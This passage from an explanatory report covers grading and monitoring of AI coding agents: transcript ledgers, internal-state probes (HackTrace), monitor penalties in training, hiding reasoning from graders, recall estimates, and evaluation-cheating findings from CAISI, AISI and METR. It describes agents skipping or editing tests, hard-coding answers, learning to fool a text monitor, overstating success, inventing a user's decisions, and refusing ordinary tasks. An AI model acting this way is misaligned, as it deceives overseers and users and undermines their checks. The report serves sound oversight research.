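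People confirmed the flagged cases, but nobody labelled every run, so the 16 are a minimum and Meerkat's recall is unknown. Searching across runs also may not have been necessary, because the Terminal-Bench answers were visible in single transcripts, where a careful grader could have found them. Comparing runs mainly helps to show that the answers came from the developer's software and not from the agent's own work.

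### Replacing the transcript with a ledger

A ledger is a short list of facts taken from a transcript, such as which tests the agent changed and when it last ran them. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a grader does better with a ledger than with the transcript. The agents in the study read a user's emails to work out what she owed her friends, then paid them; they did not write code. The researchers planted four kinds of fault: a payee's address with one wrong letter, a payment to the wrong person, a forbidden payment split into several small ones, and money taken from a budget the user had ruled out. They then added harmless activity to lengthen the runs.

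One model reads the whole transcript and lists the relevant facts without judging them. Another sees only this ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The comparison is with a single model that reads the transcript and gives the score directly. Yang and colleagues measure

Δ = μ_malicious − μ_benign

the difference between the average scores of runs with and without the fault. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and more than 50,000 tokens, the direct grader's gap was close to zero, while the ledger kept it above 1.5 for most kinds of fault.

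Yang and colleagues describe the direct grader as paranoid because it often rated harmless runs as more suspicious as they got longer. Martin and Roger found instead that graders missed more harmful actions in longer transcripts. Both problems make harmful runs harder to tell from harmless ones, but a team would notice the extra false alarms and might not notice the missed actions.

The ledger's advantage is probably overstated. Its first prompt was written for the specific kind of fault in each run, while the direct grader had to look for anything suspicious. The direct grader's prompt also included the sentence "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious," which, if followed literally, would give it a reason to excuse some of the planted faults. A fairer test would tell both graders what to look for and change only whether they see the transcript or the ledger.

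The ledger did solve the problem of refusals. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to judge split payments directly, it refused in 80% to 100% of cases, apparently because it took the prompt as a request for help with money laundering. It did not refuse to extract facts from a log. But with neutral wording, the second model sometimes failed to recognize that the listed payments formed a suspicious pattern.

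This design saves no reading, since the first model still reads the whole transcript. A running ledger, updated as the agent works, could save a great deal. Rereading the full history after each of 264 commands, as calculated earlier, means reading the equivalent of about 132 transcripts. A grader that instead reads each new command once, and each time rereads a ledger 2% as long as the transcript, reads the equivalent of 1 + 264 × 0.02, or about 6.3 transcripts. The danger is that the grader may leave out a detail that only later steps show to be important. If it omits the skipped test at step 7 of the shop run, it can't connect the skip with the final message at step 9.

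### Reading the agent's internal states

A language model's internal states are the long lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer as it writes. A probe is a small classifier that learns which patterns in these numbers tend to accompany a certain behaviour. HackTrace, the monitor introduced in *hacktrace* (October 2026), uses probes to detect cheating while the agent is still writing its code.

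The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, working on programming-contest problems. It could edit the visible tests in some runs and only its solution in others. Of the 173,561 runs in the full dataset, the researchers used 133,009 to train the probes and the other 40,552, on different problems, to test them. GPT-5.4 supplied most of the labels, based on the original and final tests, the finished files and the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched GPT-5.4's on 95.9% of the runs in an earlier part of the collection, and a person who checked 305 test runs with a model's help agreed on 97.0%.

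The main probe gives every token a score based on two layers, then averages the eight highest scores. A few suspicious tokens can therefore raise the score of an otherwise ordinary run. A combined version adds other probes and 22 simple features of the final files, such as signs that the agent changed a test.

The researchers compared cheating and honest runs on the same problem, so a monitor could not score well just by recognizing problems where cheating is likely.

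| Monitor | AUROC | Extra tokens per run | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTrace, combined | 0.997 | 0 | 8.4 ms |
| Probe that reads an added question about honesty | 0.993 | 459 | 30.8 ms |
| HackTrace, internal states only | 0.987 | 0 | 3.2 ms |
| Features of the final files only | 0.985 | 0 | 1.2 ms |
| Qwen3-8B prompted to act as a grader | 0.785 | 1,140 | 35.7 ms |

In the added-question method, the researchers append "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes", then read the model's internal states at the end of the answer. This requires an extra pass through the model, which HackTrace avoids by reusing numbers that already exist.

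The simple file features did nearly as well as the internal states, so most of the accuracy in this test was possible without looking inside the model. Among the runs where the agent could edit the tests, 98.2% of those labelled as cheating changed them, which is easy to see in the files. A difference of 0.01 in AUROC can still matter when false alarms must be rare. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined version caught 99% of the cheating, compared with 91% to 93% for the probes that use the added question. The table doesn't show how HackTrace compares with a strong grader, because the only prompted model was Qwen3-8B.

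The way the training runs were labelled affected the monitors' accuracy more than the type of monitor did. An agent may delete a failing test and still fail because of another one. If the labels count only successful cheating, this run is labelled as honest work. On problems with editable tests, monitors trained on such labels ranked cheating attempts with an AUROC between 0.13 and 0.65, so some usually ranked attempts as less suspicious than honest work. When the labels counted every attempt, the same kinds of monitor scored between 0.95 and 0.998.

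HackTrace has not yet been shown to work on long runs. The runs used to test it had at most three turns of 600 tokens, a tiny fraction of the length of a typical HackBench transcript. The method also requires access to the agent's internal states, which customers of a closed model don't have, and probes trained on one model may need retraining for another. Nor does a probe explain its score in a way that a developer could check.

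### Making the work easier to check

Developers can also restrict the agent so that its faults are easier to find. If the shop's agent had lacked permission to edit test files, its attempt at step 7 would have failed and left an error in the transcript. *Steerability via constraints*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues for applying the methods companies use with large teams of human programmers: limits on access, limits on network use, and strict coding conventions that software enforces.

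In its experiment, a small model, Gemma 4 e4b, reviewed a Python program with 11 planted backdoors, hidden ways to bypass security. The model found 54.5% of them in the unrestricted version. It found 90.9% in the version written under the coding constraints, when it also had a tool of about 200 lines for looking up documentation. The constraints and the tool each contributed to the improvement.

These percentages correspond to 6 and 10 backdoors caught. With so few, the true recall could be from about 28% to 79% without the changes and from 62% to 98% with them. The recall figures should also be reported with a false-alarm rate. Still, the approach is attractive because it may reduce both the cost of reviewing and the number of missed faults. It is less flexible, though, because an agent that can't edit tests has to stop and ask when one is wrong.

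### Graders that run code

A grader with a copy of the repository can answer questions that the transcript alone can't. For the shop run, it could remove the skip marker, run the refund test and see it fail. It could also write a new test that buys and returns a discounted order. Such a grader can judge what is worth testing, as a reader would, and get reliable results by running the code.

OpenAI uses such a grader in the monitoring system it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system works in layers. Probes screen the activity first, and a model then reviews the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads the available transcripts from the whole run, including those from before the monitored agent compacted its history.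 The investigating agent can also write and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI has the reviewer check a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, which helps it find what they miss. Activity from internal coding sessions and from the training of OpenAI's most advanced models goes straight to the reviewer.

Layered grading keeps costs down because the expensive grader, the investigator, examines only the runs that the reviewer flags. If an investigation costs 50 times as much as a review and the reviewer flags 2% of runs, adding investigations only doubles the total cost. Investigation mainly improves precision, because the investigator can't catch a faulty run that the reviewer missed. If the reviewer catches 80% of faulty runs and the investigator confirms 95% of those, the two together catch 76%.

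A grader that has tools may still use them poorly, as Setia and colleagues found when they gave one grader access to both the transcript and the system.

### Choosing the best of several attempts

Grades can improve an agent's results without changing the agent. A developer lets the agent attempt the same task several times, grades each attempt and keeps the one with the highest score. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

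1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.4, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 98%. A perfect grader would raise the success rate to that level, from the 40% expected when choosing at random. Attempts at the same task tend to fail together, so the real maximum is lower. Running eight attempts takes eight times the agent's usual computing, plus the grading.

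When a grader picks among attempts at the same task, it only has to score a sound attempt highest. Suppose it gives a sound and a faulty attempt scores of 0.9 and 0.8 on one task, and 0.3 and 0.2 on another. It picks correctly both times, but its scores would be unreliable for deciding which finished tasks a person should review, because the faulty attempt at the first task scores far higher than the sound attempt at the second.

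*SWE-RM* (2025) presents a grader built both to choose the best of several attempts and to provide rewards in training. The grader has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, and can read up to 256,000 tokens. It scores an attempt without running any code. *SWE-RM* argues that a grader that is good at choosing the best attempt may still work poorly as a reward, so it also needs a high AUROC and good calibration. The paper measures calibration by expected calibration error, which compares the average score in each band of scores with the share of attempts in that band that were correct.

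### Why a good selector can be a bad reward

Reinforcement learning also starts with several scored attempts, but it changes the agent. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

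If all eight attempts at a task are faulty, a grader used to select one does no extra harm, because any choice would fail. But when the grader's scores are used as rewards in GRPO, training still makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. This helps the agent learn from tasks it can't yet do if the grader gives near misses higher scores than hopeless attempts, but the agent learns to write confident false reports if those get the higher scores. With tests that give every failed attempt a reward of zero, the agent would learn nothing from these attempts.

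Rare grader errors also matter much more in training than in selection. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 uses a trick that the grader scores above any honest solution. The trick would appear among eight attempts only 0.8% of the time, so it would hardly affect selection, and a test of the grader on ordinary runs would probably miss it. But if each round of training doubled the odds of the trick, it would account for half of all attempts after ten rounds. Selection also becomes vulnerable with many attempts. Among 1,000 attempts, the trick would appear at least once 63% of the time.

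A model grader can still be a better reward than tests. *SWE-RM* reports that an agent trained with its grader's scores solved three percentage points more tasks at the first attempt than agents trained with feedback from running code, and that it trained faster and more stably. A gain in solved tasks is more convincing than a rise in the grader's own scores, because an agent can raise those by exploiting the grader's errors. But METR's maintainers rejected much of the work that passed a benchmark's tests, so a three-point gain on a benchmark may mean less in practice.

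Some graders score individual steps, as in the rubric-based method of *SWE-TRACE* (2026). The agent can learn from step scores which part of a long run went wrong, which it can't learn from a single final score. But scoring each step also gives the grader many more chances to reward the wrong thing.

### Penalizing cheating during training

*hacktrace* tests what happens when a monitor's score becomes part of the reward. The reward for each attempt was

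R − λψ

where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the monitor's suspicion score between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. These invented scores show why the weight matters:

| Attempt | R | ψ | Reward, λ = 0.5 | Reward, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, passes | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Cheats, passes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
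| Honest, fails | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

The monitor has clearly detected the cheating, but with a weight of 0.5 or 1, cheating still earns more than an honest failure, so an agent that can't solve a problem benefits from cheating. With these scores, honest failure earns more only when λ exceeds 1.25.

A larger weight makes small differences in suspicion scores matter more. At λ = 10, a 0.1 increase in the score cancels the whole reward for passing the tests. If the monitor's scores for honest solutions vary by more than that, the agent may learn to lower its suspicion score at the expense of solving the problem.

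The experiment trained Qwen3-8B for 120 steps, with eight attempts at one problem in each step. The table shows the share of passing solutions to problems outside the training set that involved cheating. Without a penalty, the share was 82% to 91%.

| Weight of the penalty | HackTrace | Probe with the honesty question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 53% |
| 1 | 30% | 39% |
| 2 | 2% to 3% | 16% |
| 10 | 1% to 5% | 2% to 4% |

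The HackTrace penalty, with weights of 2 and 10, also raised the share of all attempts that passed honestly from 5–8% to 27–32%. It added about 0.1 seconds to a training step of 107 seconds.

GPT-5.4 classified passing solutions as honest or cheating, and it had also labelled the monitors' training data. Cheating that GPT-5.4 misses could therefore escape both the penalty and the measurement. The hidden tests offer a partly independent check. Honest solutions that also passed these tests rose from 3–6% of attempts to 16–17%, so the agent did get better at solving the problems. But nearly half of the solutions counted as honest passes still failed the hidden tests.

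One monitor, which judged runs by the words in their text, stopped working once it became part of the reward. By step 240, its AUROC for separating cheating from honest passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and 46% of the passing solutions in training were cheating again. The agent had learned to cheat in ways that this monitor scored as honest. HackTrace, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the cheating.

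A penalty based on the 22 file features also kept working for 240 training steps, with cheating at 1.2%, so HackTrace's result doesn't show that a monitor must read internal states to survive training. HackTrace's longest test lasted 360 steps on one small model, and *hacktrace* cites earlier research in which agents learned to evade monitors of internal states. An agent that is more capable or trained for longer could still find the monitor's weak points.

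Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, suggest avoiding this problem by choosing a better training plan in advance. They note that penalties and similar measures give models an incentive to conceal cheating. Their simulator learns from a few small training runs, then predicts the step at which detectable cheating will become dominant under a new plan. The initial amount of cheating alone did not predict this step well. They used the simulator to compare different orders and mixtures of the same training tasks, and found plans that could run 96.6% longer without hacking. The method covers only detectable cheating, so it still depends on a good grader.

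### Prompted cheating and learned cheating

Cheating is often too rare to supply enough examples for training graders, so researchers instruct or strongly encourage agents to cheat. A grader trained on these examples may learn features of instructed cheating that are absent when an agent starts cheating because its training rewarded it.

*hacktrace* gives some reason for optimism, because its probes were trained on runs from before reinforcement learning and still detected most cheating after the agent had changed. But the original prompts told the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary". When the tests were read-only, the prompt also said that printing the expected answers for the example inputs would count as success, so an agent that hard-coded those answers was doing something its instructions allowed. Its internal states may differ from those of an agent that does the same thing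 against the user's wishes, so the probes' accuracy on permitted shortcuts doesn't show whether they would detect forbidden ones.

A direct test would be to train one grader on runs from agents that were prompted to cheat, and another on runs from agents that learned to cheat during training under ordinary instructions. Both would then grade runs from new agents that had learned to cheat without encouragement. The difference in recall at the same false-alarm rate would show how much the prompted examples had left out.

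### Keeping the agent's reasoning from the grader

An agent's written reasoning can be the clearest evidence of cheating. At step 7 of the shop run, the agent might run the same command after writing "I'll skip this test so that the suite passes" or "I'll skip this for now and restore it after fixing refunds".

Yet OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning under which graders would not see this evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends hiding the agent's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it. If two attempts both skip the test and only one states the reason, a grader that reads the reasoning gives that one a lower reward. Training then favours cheating without mentioning it,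 and the reasoning becomes less useful to everyone who reads it later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes the related point that a model which states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one which omits it.

Without the agent's reasoning, the grader has less evidence, which matters most for faults that leave little trace in the code, such as the deliberate underperformance in METR's tests. The grader can still penalize the skipped test, but it will have more trouble recognizing that an agent could have fixed the refund code and chose not to.

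OpenAI still lets other models read the reasoning. The reviewer that NDTV Profit describes examines it during the training of OpenAI's most advanced models, but its purpose is to raise alarms. Separating monitoring from reward works only if the alarms aren't used in the reward. Even then, developers who kept changing the training until the alarms stopped would favour models that avoid triggering them, though this pressure is much weaker than a penalty on every attempt.

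The rule is also easy to break by accident. Some of the graders used to train recent OpenAI models saw the agents' reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) by mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring in those training runs, and the AI safety organization Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. A stronger or longer-lasting reward based on the reasoning could still have a larger effect.

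Using any monitor as a reward can reduce cheating, as it did with HackTrace, but the monitor's scores then stop being independent evidence that the agent is honest. When the word-based monitor failed, the researchers could measure the failure because they had GPT-5.4's labels and a HackTrace probe that the agent had not trained against. Developers who put every monitor into the reward would have no independent way to detect such a failure.

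## Evidence from real use and from particular cases

A company that grades its agents' everyday work rarely has labels like the ones that exposed the failure of the word-based monitor. People check the flagged runs, so precision, the share of flags that are right, is fairly easy to measure. But almost nobody reads the runs that the grader passed, so recall is usually unknown.

### Estimating recall from a sample

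Suppose a company's grader reads 10,000 sessions and flags 200, and people confirm a fault in 150 of those, so precision is 75%. To estimate recall, the company has people read a random sample of 300 of the 9,800 unflagged sessions, and they find no faults.

The grader may still have missed many. If 1% of the unflagged sessions were faulty, a random sample of 300 would contain no faulty session about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, the company can't rule out a rate of 1%, which would be 98 missed sessions. In that case

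recall = 150 ÷ (150 + 98) ≈ 60%

The sample is therefore compatible with any recall from 60% to 100%. As a rule of thumb, when a random sample of n sessions contains no faults, the true fault rate could be as high as 3/n. To show that recall is at least 90%, the company would need a sample of about 1,760 sessions with no faults. Human reviewers would need 200 hours for the sample of 300 and nearly 1,200 hours for the sample of 1,760 if they took 40 minutes per run, as TRAIL's annotators did.

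This calculation assumes that the readers notice every fault. If they notice only 80%, the number of missed sessions could be as high as about 123, and recall could be as low as 55%.

A company whose grader gives suspicion scores can use its reading time better by reading more of the sessions that scored just below the threshold, since these probably contain more missed faults than a random sample. But people also have to read some sessions with very low scores, because the grader may give a low score to a session containing a fault it can't detect. Any estimate of how many faults the grader missed must then weight each session to account for how likely it was to be picked.

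Public test sets can't replace this work, because a company's own sessions may differ from them. Evaluators also had few realistic labelled transcripts for measuring a monitor's accuracy, which is why METR released MALT.

### Overstated success and weakened review in 8,600 sessions

In a study published in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 graded 8,600 real coding sessions. Some were the researchers' own, but most came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions from open-source developers. Its creators describe 6,000 sessions with more than 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls, an average of about 10 prompts and 59 tool calls per session.

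The researchers read individual sessions and chose two behaviours to measure:

- **Overstated success** means that a reasonable user who read only the agent's messages would think the work was more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. The agent need not have intended to mislead anyone.
- **Weakened review** means that the agent reduced the scrutiny of its own work without permission, for example by skipping a required review or loosening a test. It counts even if the agent told the user, but repairing a test that was really wrong does not.

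Opus 5 graded each session by its worst moment, so a fault still counted even if it was later corrected. It marked a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed bad intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

The shop run would count as weakened review because of the skipped test, and probably as overstated success because of the final message. It would be severe if the agent had written that it was skipping the test to get a passing suite, but probably not if its reasoning showed no such motive and a person still had to approve the change.

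Claude Fable turned a short description of each behaviour and some annotated transcripts into a detailed grading rubric, which the researchers rewrote where necessary. They tried it on 100 random sessions, checked some of the cases graded as severe, and compared the results with their own hand labels for a small set of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed each severe case, writing the strongest argument that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

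Opus 5 found severe weakening of review in 1.9% of sessions and severe overstatement in 1.8%. In one session, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a project and record the decisions for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer all sixteen times. Each time, the agent treated the empty answer as a particular choice by the user. It saved these invented decisions to a file and presented a summary to the user, who then asked where the answers had come from.

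Other cases were much closer. An agent that had fixed a missing link on a web page listed the link under "Verified working", although it couldn't log in to see the page. It had added the link to the code and the new version was live, so its belief that the link worked was reasonable, but it hadn't verified it. Opus 5 had a separate label for such cases, which meant that repeated grading might go each way about half the time.

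The 1.9% figure depends heavily on whose sessions the collection contains. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened review, possibly because that user had given the agent detailed review rules that it could break. Many other sessions had no review to weaken. If only a quarter of sessions had a review, for example, the rate among those sessions would be 7.6%.

The researchers also warn against using their results to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. A model that developers used mainly in projects with strict rules would have had more chances to break them. A fair comparison would have several models do the same tasks.

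The researchers mostly looked for false alarms, which makes sense when severe cases are so rare, but checking flagged cases shows little about how many the grader missed (its recall). They found omissions harder to catch than false statements, because the grader has to search the whole transcript to confirm that an agent never did something. They also couldn't always judge how much a skipped test mattered without seeing the rest of the code. The true rates could therefore be well above 2%.

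Developers' reactions are another source of evidence. Other researchers examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories for moments when the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. This measure doesn't need a grader to decide what the developer wanted, but it misses every fault that the developer overlooked. For example, the user in the broken interview noticed the invented decisions only because there had been no questions.

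### OpenAI's code reviewer

A grader can also read the proposed change instead of the transcript. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes how OpenAI uses a model to review all pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) in its internal repositories. OpenAI meant the model to fit developers' existing routine and trained it without distinguishing between code from people and code from agents.

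The reviewer worked much better with access to the full repository and to tools than with only the diff, the list of lines that a pull request adds or removes. With the shop bug, for example, a diff that changes how the shop rounds discounted totals looks correct by itself, and only a reviewer who opens the refund code will see that this code still rounds each item separately. Even with the full repository, the reviewer sometimes has to guess what the developer intended or how the program's environment behaves.

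OpenAI can set how many problems the reviewer reports. When GPT-5 had to list every possible issue, its recall was high but many comments were wrong. When it had to report only serious bugs it was sure about, its precision rose and its recall fell. Further training gave the reviewer much higher precision than the original GPT-5.

Trębacz suggests that a comment is worth making when the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of checking it and the harm a wrong comment may do. If p is the probability that the comment is right, this can be written as

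p × S > C + (1 − p) × W

where S is what a correct comment saves, C is the cost of checking it and W is the extra cost if it is wrong. Suppose checking takes 10 minutes and a wrong comment wastes another 20. If the possible bug would cost five hours, the comment is worthwhile when it has more than about a 9% chance of being right. If the problem would cost only 15 minutes, the chance has to be above 86%. A reviewer should therefore report serious problems on weaker evidence than minor ones, and a single confidence threshold for all comments would suit neither.

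More than 80% of developers' reactions to the comments were positive. This is encouraging evidence about precision, since the developers know the code and have to work with the result. It is weak evidence about recall, because nobody can react to a comment that the reviewer failed to make. Reactions can also be wrong. Trębacz recalls rejecting comments on her own code and later discovering that the reviewer had been right, in one case after an hour's work. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate comments found it hard to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs.

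OpenAI therefore also tracks whether developers change their code after a comment and how often problems remain. But developers have begun to rely on the reviewer, and some may take its approval to mean that the code is safe to release. Trębacz didn't consider this a prominent problem in November 2025. But if people read code less carefully because a model has already reviewed it, the person and model together can catch fewer bugs than the person used to catch alone. For example, a developer who used to catch 70% of bugs will miss more of them after switching to accepting the verdict of a reviewer that catches 60%.

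The reviewer and the coding agent are also both part of Codex, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz is more concerned that the agent could come to write code that its reviewer doesn't object to, and OpenAI tests for this.

### Monitoring agents inside AI companies

AI companies also grade the sessions of coding agents their own staff use. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports on a June 2026 study of this practice by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks. The researchers used public information from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to describe a typical developer, then analyzed that description with methods from aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry.

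OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with one of its strongest reasoning models, and the review arrives about 30 minutes after the session. Anthropic uses several layers of automatic monitoring, and people read about thirty summaries a week. At both companies, the result may come after someone has merged the agent's code, so it often serves as a warning after the fact. A half-hour delay matters a great deal if the agent can delete production data, but little if a change waits a day for approval.

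Neither figure measures recall. Coverage of 99.9% means that a model has read nearly everything, but it can still miss faults in what it reads. At thirty summaries a week, Anthropic's staff would need ten weeks to read 300, the size of the sample in the earlier example. Those 300 would support the same calculation only if they were chosen at random from the unflagged sessions, and a layered system is more likely to send people the most suspicious sessions. A summary may also leave out the fault.

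OpenAI sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to a stronger model, which is closer to what the calculation requires. This shows how much the first layer misses that the stronger model catches, but faults that both miss will go unnoticed unless people also read a sample. OpenAI staff say the company also runs several monitors on each session, including older models. This gives some protection if a model tends to overlook misconduct by similar models.

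The analysis identifies further weak points. When a company switches to a new agent, the agent's behaviour differs at once from its predecessor's, but the monitor continues to apply rules written for the old one. Reviewers read an agent's explanation of its code before the code itself, which makes them more likely to accept that explanation. Over months, agents add tests and documentation to the project, which reviewers then use to decide what is normal. If the agents share a blind spot, the tests gradually come to miss the same problems. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis rests on public descriptions of how monitoring is supposed to work. It therefore shows where problems could arise without measuring how often they do.

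### Fewer people reading more code

Human review is supposed to catch what automatic checks miss, but people have less time for each change as agents write more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

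The company reached its target after ten months. By then, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

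The share of pull requests on which human reviewers wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while they still approved about half without commenting. If these shares cover the same period as the growth in volume, then for every 100 pull requests before the change and 310 after it, the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people did more reviewing in total. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

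The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of silent approvals doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of time for careful reading. However, a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because some good changes need no comment and a person had less to add if the automated reviewer had already pointed out a problem.

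He and colleagues found no sudden decline in quality. Developers merged AI-written pull requests at the same rate as others. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and bug fixes didn't become more common than new features after an AI-written change. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are weak. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and the share of reversals can fall just because output is growing. If 2 in every 100 changes need reversing three months later, and output has doubled by then, reversals will be only about 1% of the current total. The measures also miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable place for AI tools, so its results may be better than average.

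*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found a similar trend in open-source AI projects, based on 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed pull requests with traces of AI use less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that it came from a few very active contributors. Human comments per thousand lines fell for pull requests both with and without traces of AI use.

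Some companies aim to reduce human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that a person remain responsible for every merge. If people stop reviewing code, the company loses the labels it needs to detect when its grader gets worse.

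### How CAISI looked for cheating

Organizations that test AI models have a strong reason to read transcripts, since cheating can make a model's score misleading. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes the grader it used to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating. Three models read each transcript. They received the score, the intended solution, a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, and examples of what to count. Each returned a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason, and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI counted a detection if the average confidence was at least 5, and people then checked every case in which cheating had led to a successful result.

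Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give the share of runs that succeeded by cheating:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
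| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed a server without using the assigned vulnerability | 4.8% |

These are minimum rates, because the grader may have missed cases. They are also averages over several models. All five runs behind the 0.2% came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so that model cheated successfully in 1% of its runs. The grader found no successful cheating by the other four models. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, and the high rate reflects those tasks as much as the models.

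CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, agents sometimes changed the tests or marked failing ones to be skipped. This did not raise their scores, because the benchmark restores the original tests before scoring.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains what made the grader more reliable. CAISI started with instructions that made the grader flag far too much, such as any use of the internet, because people can remove false alarms but can't correct misses they never see. The grading models had trouble telling from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the score. Giving them the intended solution considerably reduced false alarms on the security puzzles. Disagreements among the three models often revealed an unclear rule.

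Some apparent cheating was the evaluators' fault. The instructions for CVE-Bench had banned looking up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code. Clearer rules also reduced the grader's false alarms. CAISI also found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, unlike other evaluators, and it now runs coding tests offline.

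CAISI's experience contributed to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide written with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other evaluators. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes the method as a loop in which evaluators design a scanner, check its results and revise it. A scanner is a program or prompt that looks for one feature in a large set of transcripts.

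### What AISI found in its transcripts

AISI made one of its most useful findings without needing a grader. It examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 security tasks ten times. Staff read a sample by hand, then measured simple properties of the whole set. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and almost all of the agent's messages in them were refusals. The model had submitted these refusals as answers, calling the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

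The test scores had counted these attempts as ordinary failures. If a model succeeds in 35% of its attempts but refuses to try in 30%, it succeeds in half of the attempts it doesn't refuse. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused. The models date from February 2024 to May 2025. AISI also used a language model to scan for other problems, but only on some of the tasks and one message at a time. It didn't check how accurate these scans were.

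By July 2026, AISI had a more advanced grader that read the whole run, including the agent's reasoning, and labelled individual actions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all the models it examined tried to cheat in some security tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This figure includes failed attempts, so it isn't comparable with CAISI's rates of successful cheating.

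AISI revised the grader several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how often it missed cheating that people had found by hand. That estimate may be too low, because the test leaves out the kinds of cheating that people overlook. AISI therefore presents its rates as minimums. AISI also has people review the transcripts for its published capability results, and states that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has raised those results.

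Asking the agents whether they had cheated was a poor way to find out. When AISI asked, the agents didn't always mention what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

Monitoring computer systems can catch actions that nobody was looking for in the transcripts. One of AISI's tests was impossible because of a configuration error, and the agent triggered a security alert when it tried to reach AISI's evaluation system from an outside service. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case in which the security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and only then discovered that agents in a routine test had acted against real people and organizations. Such alerts depend on network activity and don't require a correct reading of a long transcript. They would not catch a fault like the skipped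 refund test, which causes no unusual traffic.

### One evaluation, three results

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. AISI cites this evaluation as one that cheating significantly affected.

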